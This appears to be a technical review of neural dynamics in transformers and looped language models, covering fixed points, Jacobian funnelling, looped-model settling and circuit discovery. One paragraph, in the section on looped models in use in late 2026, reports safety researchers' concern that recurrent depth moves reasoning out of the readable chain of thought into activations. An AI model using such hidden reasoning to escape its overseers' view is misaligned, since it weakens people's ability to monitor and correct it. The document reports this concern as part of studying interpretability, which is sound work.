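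This is a successful population explanation. It describes the procedure without mentioning any particular unit, and it holds for nearly all the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained, across four architectures and three datasets. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a similar result for tasks with $N$ categories, in which the attractors have $N-1$ dimensions, so three categories form a triangle instead of a line.

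However, the network mostly just counts positive and negative words, and a classifier that ignores word order did almost as well on Yelp (93.4% against 95.1%) and slightly better on film reviews from IMDB. The linear approximation was off by about 10% per step, and the errors built up over a review, so it could not replace the network. The team also could not explain how the network handled phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this problem with an artificial task in which "extremely" affected the next word and "not" affected the next four. The network again had a line attractor, and the modifiers' effects corresponded to other directions, along which activity decayed quickly.

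### Why the search does not carry over to layers

To apply the method within a forward pass, one would treat layers as time steps. A state $h$ is then a fixed point of layer 10 if that layer adds nothing to it, that is, if $f_{10}(h) = 0$. But layer 11 has different weights, so it will generally change that state.

Suppose a network has three layers, and each layer moves a number halfway towards its own target. The targets are 1, −1 and 3. Each layer has a stable fixed point at its target, with eigenvalue ½.

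| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.375 |
| Second run | 8 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 2.375 |
| Difference | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The number never settles in either run, because the target keeps changing. Nevertheless, the two runs end up much closer together than they started.

One could instead treat the layer number as an input to a single large update rule. The transformer then becomes a recurrent network whose input changes at every step, a case that Sussillo and Barak left for later work. Their results suggest that this case is hard because fixed points can depend on the input. One of their networks produced sine waves at 51 frequencies and had a different fixed point for each frequency, which existed only while the network received the corresponding input. In a transformer, attention adds another changing input, since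 each layer also reads the streams of other tokens.

A transformer's state also has few steps in which to settle. In a model with 32 layers, a displacement that shrank by 10% per layer would end at 3% of its original size, but one that shrank by 1% per layer would end at 72%. Decay along the slow direction in the sentiment network would be barely noticeable over so few steps. Looped models, which apply the same layers many times, can avoid both problems.

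### The path through Llama's layers

Even without fixed points, researchers can record how the residual stream changes with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers and a 4,096-unit residual stream. They ran the model on 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and recorded the last token's stream before every attention layer and every MLP, which gave 64 steps per passage.

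A unit's value at one step correlated strongly with its value at the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rising from there. Fernando and Guitchounts found this notable because the stream has no privileged basis, i.e. the architecture does not single out its coordinates. But since layers only add to the stream, one would expect high correlations if the additions are small compared with what is already there.

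The residual stream also moved further at each step as it went deeper, with the sharpest increase in the last third of the model, whereas a state approaching a fixed point would slow down. The vectors grew longer at the same time, and consecutive vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions, so the stream's direction became steadier even though its position did not.

They then plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change at each step. The points traced loops, averaging 10.74 rotations per unit over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They likened the loops to unstable periodic orbits, which a system would repeat forever if it started exactly on one but would leave after the slightest disturbance.

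The axes account for at least some of this rotation. When the rate of change is positive, the activation rises and the point moves right, and when it is negative, the point moves left. Anything that repeatedly goes up and down will trace loops in the same direction, as a sine wave does. The shuffled control probably came out near zero because shuffling broke the link between a value and its rate of change, in which case the control doesn't test for this effect. A periodic orbit also requires a single update rule that eventually returns the whole state to where it was, but each of Llama's 32 layers applies a different rule.

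When the residual stream was compressed to two dimensions, its average path was a curve that straightened in later layers. This is weak evidence of structure, because methods such as principal component analysis produce curves from almost any smooth series.

Their perturbation test comes closest to a test for attractors. They laid a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, over the plane of the first two principal components. They converted each point back into a full vector, replaced the model's own vector with it at a chosen layer (which "teleported" the stream to that point), and followed the stream for the next 12 steps. If the normal path attracts nearby states, the displaced streams should return to it.

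Streams displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned fairly close to the normal path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far away, and those displaced at layer 31 recovered even less well, though they had hardly any layers left in which to do so. Recovery was therefore best in the middle of the model, although the abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.

A real return would be interesting, because a displacement stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. But the test used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." It also replaced the stream with a vector built from two components and an average, which erased whatever the other 4,094 dimensions contained about that prompt. The stream could return to the right place in a two-dimensional picture without returning in the other dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts note that such large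 jumps may not reveal how a model handles subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another text.

A trajectory can be useful even if it doesn't lead to an attractor. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that picks the correct answer to a question from how the residual stream changes between layers. This is a population method because it relies on movement through a space. On one science benchmark, using only these changes gave the right answer for 62.2% of questions, compared with 68.6% for a linear classifier on the state at a single middle layer. Adding limited information about the stream's position improved accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks by up to 12% over using the changes alone.

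### How small changes spread through the layers

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), Fernando and Guitchounts skipped the search for fixed points but kept the last two steps of fixed-point analysis, since one can compute a Jacobian at any state, not only at a fixed point. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, they computed how a tiny change in the incoming residual stream changes the outgoing one, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages.

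About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex numbers, which come in pairs and correspond to rotating a plane while stretching or shrinking it. They interpret this as a sign that transformers process information through rotations. But a matrix of this size filled with random numbers would have only about 50 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so roughly 99% of its eigenvalues would be complex too. Their other measures are more informative:

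| Measure | Definition | Result in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number | The largest factor by which the layer stretches any direction, divided by the smallest | About a million in layers 0–4, 100 to 1,000 in layers 5–19, and 100,000 to a million in layers 20–31 |
| Self-alignment | Overlap between the 64 directions the layer stretches most and the directions it sends them to (1 for a symmetric matrix, about 0.016 by chance) | Rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29 |
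| Henrici departure | How much of the matrix's size its eigenvalues leave unexplained, from 0 to 1 | Falls from 0.91 to 0.47 |

Early layers thus turn most changes in a different direction, while late layers mostly preserve their direction. Much of this trend comes from the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the effect of the layer's computation, and the identity makes up a growing share of the Jacobian in later layers. With the identity removed, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 throughout.

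Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the effect of a small change at the start on the final state. To count how many directions matter in this product, they used the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions. If it stretches $k$ directions equally and flattens the rest, the effective rank is $k$. In Llama it was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma's was 5.9, out of 2,560 dimensions.

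OLMo's published checkpoints include the random weights from before training, which gave Fernando and Guitchounts a baseline with the same architecture. The effective rank of the whole stack was about 326 before training and 42 after it. This roughly eightfold fall is smaller than the two orders of magnitude they describe, but it suggests that training causes most of the funnelling. The true gap may be larger, because they kept only the 512 largest factors when multiplying layers, which capped the effective rank at 512.

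### What removing non-normality does

Eigenvalues don't fully determine what a matrix does to a displacement. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeated application eventually shrinks every displacement toward zero. But the displacement (0, 1) first grows about tenfold, to (10, 0.5), and then becomes (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125) and (5, 0.0625). It grows because the entry 10 adds ten times the second coordinate to the first at each step, while the first coordinate has no effect on the second. Matrices like this one, without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, are called non-normal.

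Applying $J$ once also funnels states toward a single line, because it stretches one direction by a factor of about 10 and shrinks another to about 2.5% of its length. Its effective rank is therefore almost exactly 1. Replacing the 10 in $J$ with 0 raises the effective rank to 2 without changing the eigenvalues.

Fernando and Guitchounts did the same to whole models, using the Schur decomposition. This rewrites any square matrix in perpendicular axes chosen so that the eigenvalues lie on the diagonal, one-way connections lie above it, and everything below is zero. They removed or doubled the one-way connections in every layer's Jacobian and recomputed the effective rank of the full stack.

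| Model | Connections removed | As trained | Connections doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

(The trained figures differ slightly from those above, especially for OLMo, because they come from a separate calculation.) The one-way connections therefore cause a large part of the funnelling. Replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so their total size doesn't explain the effect. But 45 directions out of 4,096 is still a narrow funnel, so in Llama the eigenvalues and axes also contribute.

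Training also changed which units the layers amplify. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped units whose activations rise and fall together, then compared units connected to many groups with units connected mostly to one. Before OLMo was trained, the units connected to many groups did not have a significantly larger effect on the next state in any of its 32 layers. They did in 14 layers at an intermediate checkpoint and in 24 at the end of training. The differences were moderate, and in Gemma the units connected mostly to one group more often had the larger effect.

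Their measurements don't support their conclusion that the bottleneck limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output. A Jacobian describes only the effects of tiny changes around one state. The model can use different directions for different texts, and averaging over 1,000 passages hides this. A direction that contributes little to the effective rank still transmits some signal. They also computed each Jacobian without any earlier tokens to attend to, so the funnel leaves out how layers move information between tokens.

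### Contraction without an attractor

If most small changes to the residual stream end up along about seven directions, two slightly different starting states will differ at the end mainly along those directions. In that sense the layers contract the space, much as the three-layer example brought 0 and 8 closer together. But the number in that example did not settle, and neither does Llama's residual stream, which changes most near the end.

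The contraction is also only relative, because the one-way connections increase the overall size of the combined Jacobian by several orders of magnitude, so differences along the few surviving directions grow. A stable fixed point would shrink differences in every direction, and a line attractor would at most preserve those along the line. Growth makes sense for a language model, since changing one word of a prompt can change which token should come next.

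Some theorists have proved a stronger kind of convergence in simplified transformers, where the tokens of a text approach one another. They treat each token's vector as a particle on a sphere, with depth as time. In the simplest version, attention pulls each token towards the others, and most strongly towards those it already resembles. Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, build on earlier proofs that use an energy, which for $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is

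$$E = \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(e^{\beta} - e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favors similar tokens over dissimilar ones. The energy is zero only when all the tokens coincide, and attention never increases it. But the energy can stop falling before it reaches zero when the tokens have formed several clusters that barely attract one another.

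Agazzi and colleagues added MLPs with random weights that differ from layer to layer. Within a layer, every token goes through the same MLP, so the same random field pushes all of them. Under certain conditions, this breaks up the stalled clusters, and the average energy then falls exponentially towards zero. In one simulation, 64 tokens gathered into clusters over 2,000 layers with attention switched off. The tokens meet at a random point that depends on the MLPs, so they can converge on one another without approaching a fixed destination.

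We can infer little from these proofs about how a trained model behaves, because they apply to random MLP weights, as at the start of training. They also assume that every layer has the same attention weights, which restores much of the repetition that ordinary transformers lack. A model whose tokens had fully merged would be useless, since it would make the same prediction after every word. Training may still have to counteract a tendency to cluster, and a model could use partial clusters to group related tokens.

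### Memory without an attractor in recurrent circuits

Brains may not always use their loops to hold information in attractors, although the comparison so far has assumed that they do. Goldman's *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that a network can also remember something by passing activity along a chain of states.

Suppose a chain has four states and each passes its activity on to the next. An input of 1 produces (1, 0, 0, 0), then (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The sum stays at 1 for all four steps, so a readout that adds up the states can recover the input, although no state holds it for more than one step. If more inputs arrive, the sum is the total of those from the last four steps. Each input is lost after four steps, so a chain has to be long enough for its task.

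Each state in the chain can be a pattern of activity across many neurons instead of a single neuron. The neurons may then all connect to one another, so the wiring looks recurrent even though the patterns still follow a fixed order. The eigenvalues do not reveal this order. In the chain of four they are all zero, whereas a line attractor needs one close to 1. Goldman's networks could also reproduce the changing patterns of firing seen in some memory tasks, which attractor models do not easily explain. Both accounts remain in use, and Ritter and Chadwick (2026) compare them as rival models of working memory.

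Neuroscientists use the Schur decomposition to find hidden chains, as Fernando and Guitchounts did for transformers. *Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* applies it to connections estimated from recorded spikes and measures the proportion of activity that comes from one-way connections. This proportion is the square of the Henrici departure, and by this measure one-way connections make up about 83% of the Jacobian in Llama's early layers and 22% near the end. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* uses the same decomposition to study how activity in one direction can briefly amplify activity in another while an animal makes a decision.

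Because a single pass through a transformer doesn't settle, basins of attraction can't explain it. This weakens the argument from neuroscience somewhat, but some population explanations of brains don't rely on basins either. Researchers studying a brain have to work out whether a memory depends on a chain or an attractor, which can look alike in a partial recording, whereas they know the order of a transformer's layers from its architecture.

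## Looped language models, in which settling returns

A looped model applies one block of layers several times within a forward pass, so the same update repeats and fixed points become possible again. Researchers can use looped models to test whether attention heads and MLPs are incapable of settling or whether their usual arrangement prevents it.

### How a looped model works

In a typical looped model, a few opening layers run once and turn the tokens into vectors $e$. A block of layers then runs repeatedly, each time starting from the state that the last repetition produced. Finally, a few closing layers run once and turn the result into a prediction. Many designs also feed $e$ back into the block at every repetition, which researchers call input injection. If $F$ stands for the whole block and $t$ counts the loops, then

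$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, e).$$

Since $e$ stays the same while the model processes a given text, every loop applies the same map. A state with $F(x^*, e) = x^*$ is therefore a real fixed point, and the eigenvalue analysis developed for recurrent networks applies to it.

Suppose the state is a single number and the rule is $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + e$, where $e$ is the input. With $e = 3$, a state that starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, and a state that starts at 100 also approaches 6. The fixed point is $2e$, so it depends on the input but not on the starting state. Without input injection, the rule would be $0.5x_t$, and the state would shrink towards 0 for every text, losing all information about the input. If the rule were $x_t + e$, the state would grow by 3 at every loop and never settle.

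### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four looped models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. Two of them, Huginn-0125 and Parcae 770M, were looped from the start of training and use input injection. The third was an ordinary Llama model that other researchers converted into a looped one. The fourth, Ouro 1.4B, has no input injection and no separate opening or closing layers.

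They let each model loop 128 times and used the final state as an approximate fixed point. Then they measured how far each layer's output was from it at every earlier loop. In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, the distance fell quickly and stayed small. In Ouro, the state kept drifting. The distance has to reach zero at loop 128 even in a model that drifts, so the evidence for settling is the early fall. The vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point, but a few did not.

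When a block settles, its layers do not stop changing the state. Recall the network whose three layers move a number halfway towards 1, −1 and 3 in turn. Repeating those three layers from a start at 0 gives:

| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 0.500 | −0.250 | 1.375 |
| Loop 2 | 1.188 | 0.094 | 1.547 |
| Loop 3 | 1.273 | 0.137 | 1.568 |
| Limit | 1.286 | 0.143 | 1.571 |

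Each layer's output approaches its own limit, so the state ends up cycling through the same three values, which Blayney and colleagues call a cyclic fixed point. They prove that whenever a block reaches a fixed point, every layer inside it does too, and they observed such cycles in the trained models.

When the state settles, the attention patterns settle too, because a head's pattern changes from one loop to the next by at most a constant times the change in its input. Once a model has settled, a circuit explanation of how a layer moves information between tokens in one loop therefore also applies to later loops.

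### When a loop is stable

Blayney and colleagues analyse stability by splitting the update into a part that carries the old state over, a part that adds the input, and a nonlinear remainder:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e).$$

Without the remainder, the state converges from every starting state only if the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In a standard residual stream without injection, each layer adds to the old state without shrinking it, so $A$ is the identity matrix $I$ and its spectral radius is exactly 1, as in the rule $x_t + e$ above. Many designs with injection multiply the state and the input by a learned matrix at the start of each loop, and that matrix's usual random initial values give $A$ a spectral radius below 1.

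Training did not undo this. The spectral radius was 0.48 in the converted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in similar conversions of TinyLlama and OLMo-2. It was 0.24 in Huginn, but that number means little because the equation does not hold for models that rescale their residual stream to a standard size, as Huginn and Ouro do.

Even where the equation holds, the condition on $A$ is only a guide, because the remainder can stabilise or destabilise the loop. In the three-layer example, $A = 1$ because each layer carries over its whole input. The number still settles because what each layer adds moves it towards the target.

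Some of the stability comes from the architecture and is present before training. Among 12-layer models with random weights, most designs with injection were stable, and none without it were. The exception among those with injection used Ouro's way of normalising the stream, so adding injection might not be enough to make Ouro settle. In one design without injection, the vectors grew without limit. Each loop's contribution became small by comparison, so comparing only the directions of successive states made the design appear to converge. The residual stream of an ordinary Llama gives a similar impression, because its direction becomes steadier while its position changes faster.

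One experiment isolated the effect of stability by training small versions of Parcae with a single number $\rho$ in place of the matrix $A$. Training used an average of 8 loops and never more than 16. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse when the model ran for more loops than in training. With $\rho = 0.25$, predictions stayed steady and the layers behaved consistently for up to 128 loops. Earlier results fit this pattern, since extra loops harm Ouro's performance but leave Huginn's unchanged or improve it. The Parcae experiment is better evidence, because Ouro and Huginn differ in many other ways.

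### Each loop resembles a whole transformer

In an ordinary transformer, layers at different depths tend to do different jobs. Early layers often spread their attention over many tokens, middle layers produce the states that a simple classifier can best use to answer questions, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues looked for these stages in looped models and found that the block usually repeats them in every loop.

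In the converted models, the opening and closing layers handled the first and last stages, while the block repeated the middle ones. This is unsurprising because these models began as ordinary transformers. But Ouro, trained from scratch, also came to resemble the Llama family, and Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with only one loop. Because Ouro has no closing layers, its block has to prepare a prediction by the end of each loop. In later loops, the block's early layers partly undo this preparation before its late layers repeat it.

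Huginn did not resemble any known ordinary model, perhaps because it normalises the stream at every layer. Its loops gradually improved the same state. The accuracy of classifiers trained on its states rose steeply for about ten loops and then levelled off.

Ouro repeats its stages within the number of loops it was trained on, even though it doesn't settle. Researchers can therefore explain a loop in terms of familiar stages without first finding an attractor.

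### Tokens settle at different depths

Each loop updates every token in a prompt, but the tokens can settle at different times. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled once the change in its state fell below 2% per loop and stayed there. Tokens in the same text settled after very different numbers of loops, and some settled before the tokens that preceded them. The rank correlation between a token's position and the loop at which it settled was only 0.14.

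A token can presumably settle before an earlier one if it attends only weakly to it, so tokens may not settle in order from left to right, even though each can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The text as a whole reaches a fixed point only when its slowest token does, so a single measurement of the joint state would hide most of the variation between tokens.

Huang and colleagues also give conditions under which a token has exactly one fixed point. The keys and values it reads from earlier tokens must converge, and each update must multiply the distance between any two possible states of the token by no more than a constant below 1. The token then can't have two fixed points, because an update would leave both unchanged and so wouldn't shrink the distance between them.

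Looped models normally store separate keys and values for every loop. If a model's states have settled, those from the last loop should be able to replace the rest, which gives a practical test of settling. This replacement hardly affects Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy collapses.

Whether a looped model settles can depend on how it was trained. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with exactly five loops and let the training signal reach all of them, keeping only the last loop's keys and values raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21%. Running the model for 64 loops raised it by more than 25%. When the training signal reached only the last two loops, the increases were at most 3% and 2%, respectively. A plausible explanation is that full training lets each of the five loops learn a different job, while training through only the last two favors loops that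 all improve the state in the same way.

### Solving for the fixed point directly

If a loop is going to settle, a model can search for its endpoint instead of running a set number of loops. The Attractor Models that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, introduced in May 2026 do this in two steps:

1. A normal transformer, the backbone, proposes an output vector $y_0$ for each token.
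2. A second, usually smaller network computes $y_{t+1} = T(y_t, y_0)$. A solver uses several past states at once to find a vector that this update leaves almost unchanged, and stops when the remaining change is small enough or it reaches a maximum number of steps.

The second network receives $y_0$ at every step because it could otherwise settle at a point unrelated to the backbone's proposal. Other looped models inject the input for the same reason. The developers don't need to store every step for training, because they can compute the training signal from the endpoint alone. One of these models, with 770 million parameters, outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion that had trained on twice as many tokens. Another, with 27 million, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples.

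Despite the name, the method does not guarantee that the endpoint is an attractor. A solver can find a fixed point even if simply repeating the loop would move the state away from it, just as the search for fixed points in recurrent networks found saddles. Showing that the endpoint is an attractor would also require disturbing the state and checking that it returns.

During training, the backbone's first proposal moved closer to the fixed point, and by the end Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver with little loss in performance. Huang and colleagues similarly trained a small network to predict where a looped model's states would end up while reading a prompt, which lowered benchmark scores by 1.0 to 4.5 points. So a network can learn to produce in one pass roughly what settling would produce. If a brain settles on an answer that a transformer computes without settling, the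 difference in dynamics need not mean that they have different abilities.

### How these fixed points differ from attractors in brains

In a Hopfield network, the connections store a set of memories as stable states. An incomplete cue puts the network near one of these states, and the network then settles into it, which completes the memory. In a looped model, each text changes the map that the loop applies and therefore moves the fixed point. The fixed point contains the result of processing that text and is not one of a set stored in the weights.

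Attractor models of the brain usually have several stable states under the same input. The fly's compass has one for each heading, and which one is active depends on how the fly has turned. In models of decisions, two stable states may correspond to the two choices, with a saddle on the border between them. Under the conditions that Huang and colleagues describe, a looped model instead reaches the same endpoint from every starting state for a given input. Real models may not meet those conditions exactly. Blayney and colleagues showed that runs settle, but this leaves open whether a different starting state could lead to a different endpoint. Huginn starts each run from a random state, so researchers can test this by repeating a prompt.

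The third difference is that a brain can keep a state active after its cause has gone, as when prefrontal neurons keep firing while a monkey remembers a picture. A looped model with injection receives its input again at every loop. If the injection stopped, the linear part, with a spectral radius of 0.48, would retain only about 3% of the earlier state after five loops. This rapid decay is useful because it removes the influence of the starting state. The model gets information about earlier tokens from stored keys and values, as ordinary transformers do.

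Looped models are therefore more like a visual system taking a little longer to recognise a difficult picture that is still in view than like a brain holding a memory. This matters for the population view as Barack and Krakauer define it. If each text has only one fixed point, that point's basin of attraction is the whole state space, so basins cannot distinguish representations. An explanation would have to refer to where the fixed point lies and how it moves when the text changes.

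### Looped models in use in late 2026

At least one very widely used model has a loop. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI offers the model to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and to developers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Some safety researchers worry that looping moves reasoning out of the written chain of thought, where people can read it, and into activations. Several of the researchers Kahn quotes worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

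OpenAI has not said which layers Astra repeats or how many times. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that its current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, counted in steps that have to run one after another, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). That rules out running a large block of layers dozens of times.

Other developers have published their designs. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes the flagship model of the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) quotes Thinking Machines Lab on its Inkling 2 Mini, and Raschka lists several open models in an online gallery of architectures.

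| Model | Layers in the loop | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | 28 of 78 | 2 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | The middle layers | 3 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | All 22 | 2 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | All 48 | 4 |

A model that makes only two or three passes has little time to settle. If each pass halved the distance to a fixed point, a quarter of the distance would remain after two passes and an eighth after three. GLM-5.4 does not seem to approach a fixed point. In an early version, the activations grew from pass to pass, so Z.ai added gates that control how much of each update the model keeps. After training, the model kept only part of the first pass's update but all of the second's, whereas a state that was close to settling would change less with each pass.

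Z.ai used looping to add depth without adding parameters. In its test with 30-billion-parameter models, the looped version used about 10% more training compute. It scored higher on all five benchmarks and wrote 2% to about 15% fewer tokens, and these gains do not depend on fixed points.

The usual lack of settling in transformers thus comes from how developers build and train them. The converted Llama has the same kinds of attention heads and MLPs as the original, but it settles when its layers repeat with the input injected. Repeating the layers isn't enough to produce settling, as Ouro's drift and the five-loop training experiment show. An interpretability researcher therefore can't assume that a commercial model has attractors just because it is looped.

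## Neural wiring, the shared residual stream and what counts as a circuit

Circuit explanations require connections but not attractors. In a nervous system, anatomy determines which direct connections exist. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes two kinds in the roundworm: chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter onto another, and gap junctions, which let electrical current pass between cells. If two neurons share neither, a wired signal can travel between them only through other cells. Researchers can therefore use the wiring to rule out many possible circuits before recording any activity.

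A transformer's architecture rules out far fewer connections than the brain's wiring does. All components share the residual stream, so each one can read what any earlier one wrote.

### Links measured by strength

Elhage and colleagues describe the link between two components as a product of two matrices. Suppose an earlier component has internal activations $a$ and adds $W_O a$ to the stream. A later component reads the stream through its input weights $W_I$, so the earlier one contributes

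$$W_I W_O\, a$$

to what it receives. The product $W_I W_O$ is a matrix of virtual weights. The model doesn't store this matrix, but the two components interact as if it joined them directly, however many layers lie between them.

For example, in a residual stream with only two coordinates, an MLP neuron that writes in the direction (2, 1) adds (6, 3) to the stream when its activation is 3. Three later neurons read the result with different input weights.

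| Input weights of the later neuron | Virtual weight | Signal it receives |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 15 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |

The last neuron reads the same vector as the others but receives nothing, because its input weights are orthogonal to the direction of the write. A second writer using the direction (1, −2) would reach this neuron with a strength of 5 and the first reader with a strength of 0, so the two writer-reader pairs could share the stream without interfering. But two coordinates allow only two mutually orthogonal directions, so a third writer would overlap with at least one of the first two.

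Real models have the same shortage of dimensions on a larger scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLPs have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Most links are therefore weak rather than absent. A strong link can also have less effect than its virtual weights suggest, because some neurons and attention heads seem to erase information from the stream by writing the negative of what they read.

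### Counting the links

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so they can't read one another, but the MLP can read the heads in its own layer. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer $l$ has $1 + 13l$ possible sources, namely the embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer. An MLP has 12 more. The output can read the embedding and all 156 components. The total is

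$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} 12(1+13l) \;+\; \sum_{l=0}^{11} (13+13l) \;+\; 157 \;=\; 10{,}440 + 1{,}014 + 157 \;=\; 11{,}611 .$$

Each head has three separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and it sets its attention weights by comparing the queries with the keys. Counting these inputs separately triples the first term and gives 32,491 links, the figure *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses.

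Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, went down to single neurons, which gives about 630 million pairs in the same model. He measured each link by

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_I W_O \rVert}{\lVert W_I \rVert \, \lVert W_O \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 when no signal gets through and can't exceed 1. In the example above, it is 1, 0.32 and 0. Between random directions in a stream with $d$ dimensions, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, so a typical value in GPT-2 small would be about 0.036.

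Most pairs of neurons are near this chance level, but about 141,000 pairs have a $C$ of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance. So neurons have something like specific wiring, with a small number of strong links among hundreds of millions of weak ones.

Among attention heads, by contrast, links from one head's output into another's keys were significantly stronger than chance in 55% of head pairs in GPT-2 small and significantly weaker in 34%. In the weaker pairs, one head writes to parts of the residual stream that the other hardly reads, which is the nearest thing in a transformer to a missing synapse. Checkpoints from throughout the training of the Pythia models show that the weak links appeared only after the strong ones, so the models learned to separate some heads.

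Because so many head pairs exceed chance, Wang needed a stricter cut-off. He compared each link with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads. A standard clustering method then divided the heads into five groups. One group, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads. Fixing the group's outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict repeated random text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size from the same layers. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, perhaps because other heads in the group can partly compensate for their loss.

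The test covered only the one group whose function Wang already knew. A map made from weights shows the channels a model could use, which may differ from those it does use. For example, two components can be strongly linked but never active on the same text.

### Choosing the edges for a task

Since the architecture permits every forward link, researchers usually define a circuit as the small set of links, or edges, that a model needs for a particular task. One such task is making a verb agree with its subject. Hanna and colleagues' procedure goes roughly as follows:

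1. They pair each prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". They also choose a measure, here the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.
2. For each edge, they estimate how much the measure would change if the reader received the writer's output from the corrupted prompt and everything else it reads stayed the same. This is possible because a reader's input is a sum, and an experimenter can swap one term.
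3. They keep a chosen number of edges with large estimated effects and drop any component left without an input or an output.
4. They run the model on the original prompt with every edge outside the circuit corrupted, and check whether the behaviour survives.

The last step gives a faithfulness score. If the full model scores $b$ on the original prompts and $b'$ on the corrupted ones, a circuit that scores $m$ has a faithfulness of $(m - b')/(b - b')$. For example, if $b = 0.8$, $b' = -0.6$ and $m = 0.59$, the faithfulness is 0.85.

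Testing 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, so edge attribution patching approximates all the tests at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the writer's output by the gradient of the result with respect to the reader's input. This can miss an important edge if the gradient is near zero at the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over five inputs on the line between the corrupted prompt and the original. On many tasks this produced more faithful circuits, even though both methods chose many of the same components as earlier manual work. A circuit can share many components with the accepted one and still leave out edges that the behaviour needs.

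### One task, several circuits

The size of a circuit depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives faithfulness scores for circuits of different sizes on indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Four edges were enough for a score of 0.87, but 0.98 took dozens. A researcher who required 0.85 would therefore report a far smaller circuit than one who required 0.95.

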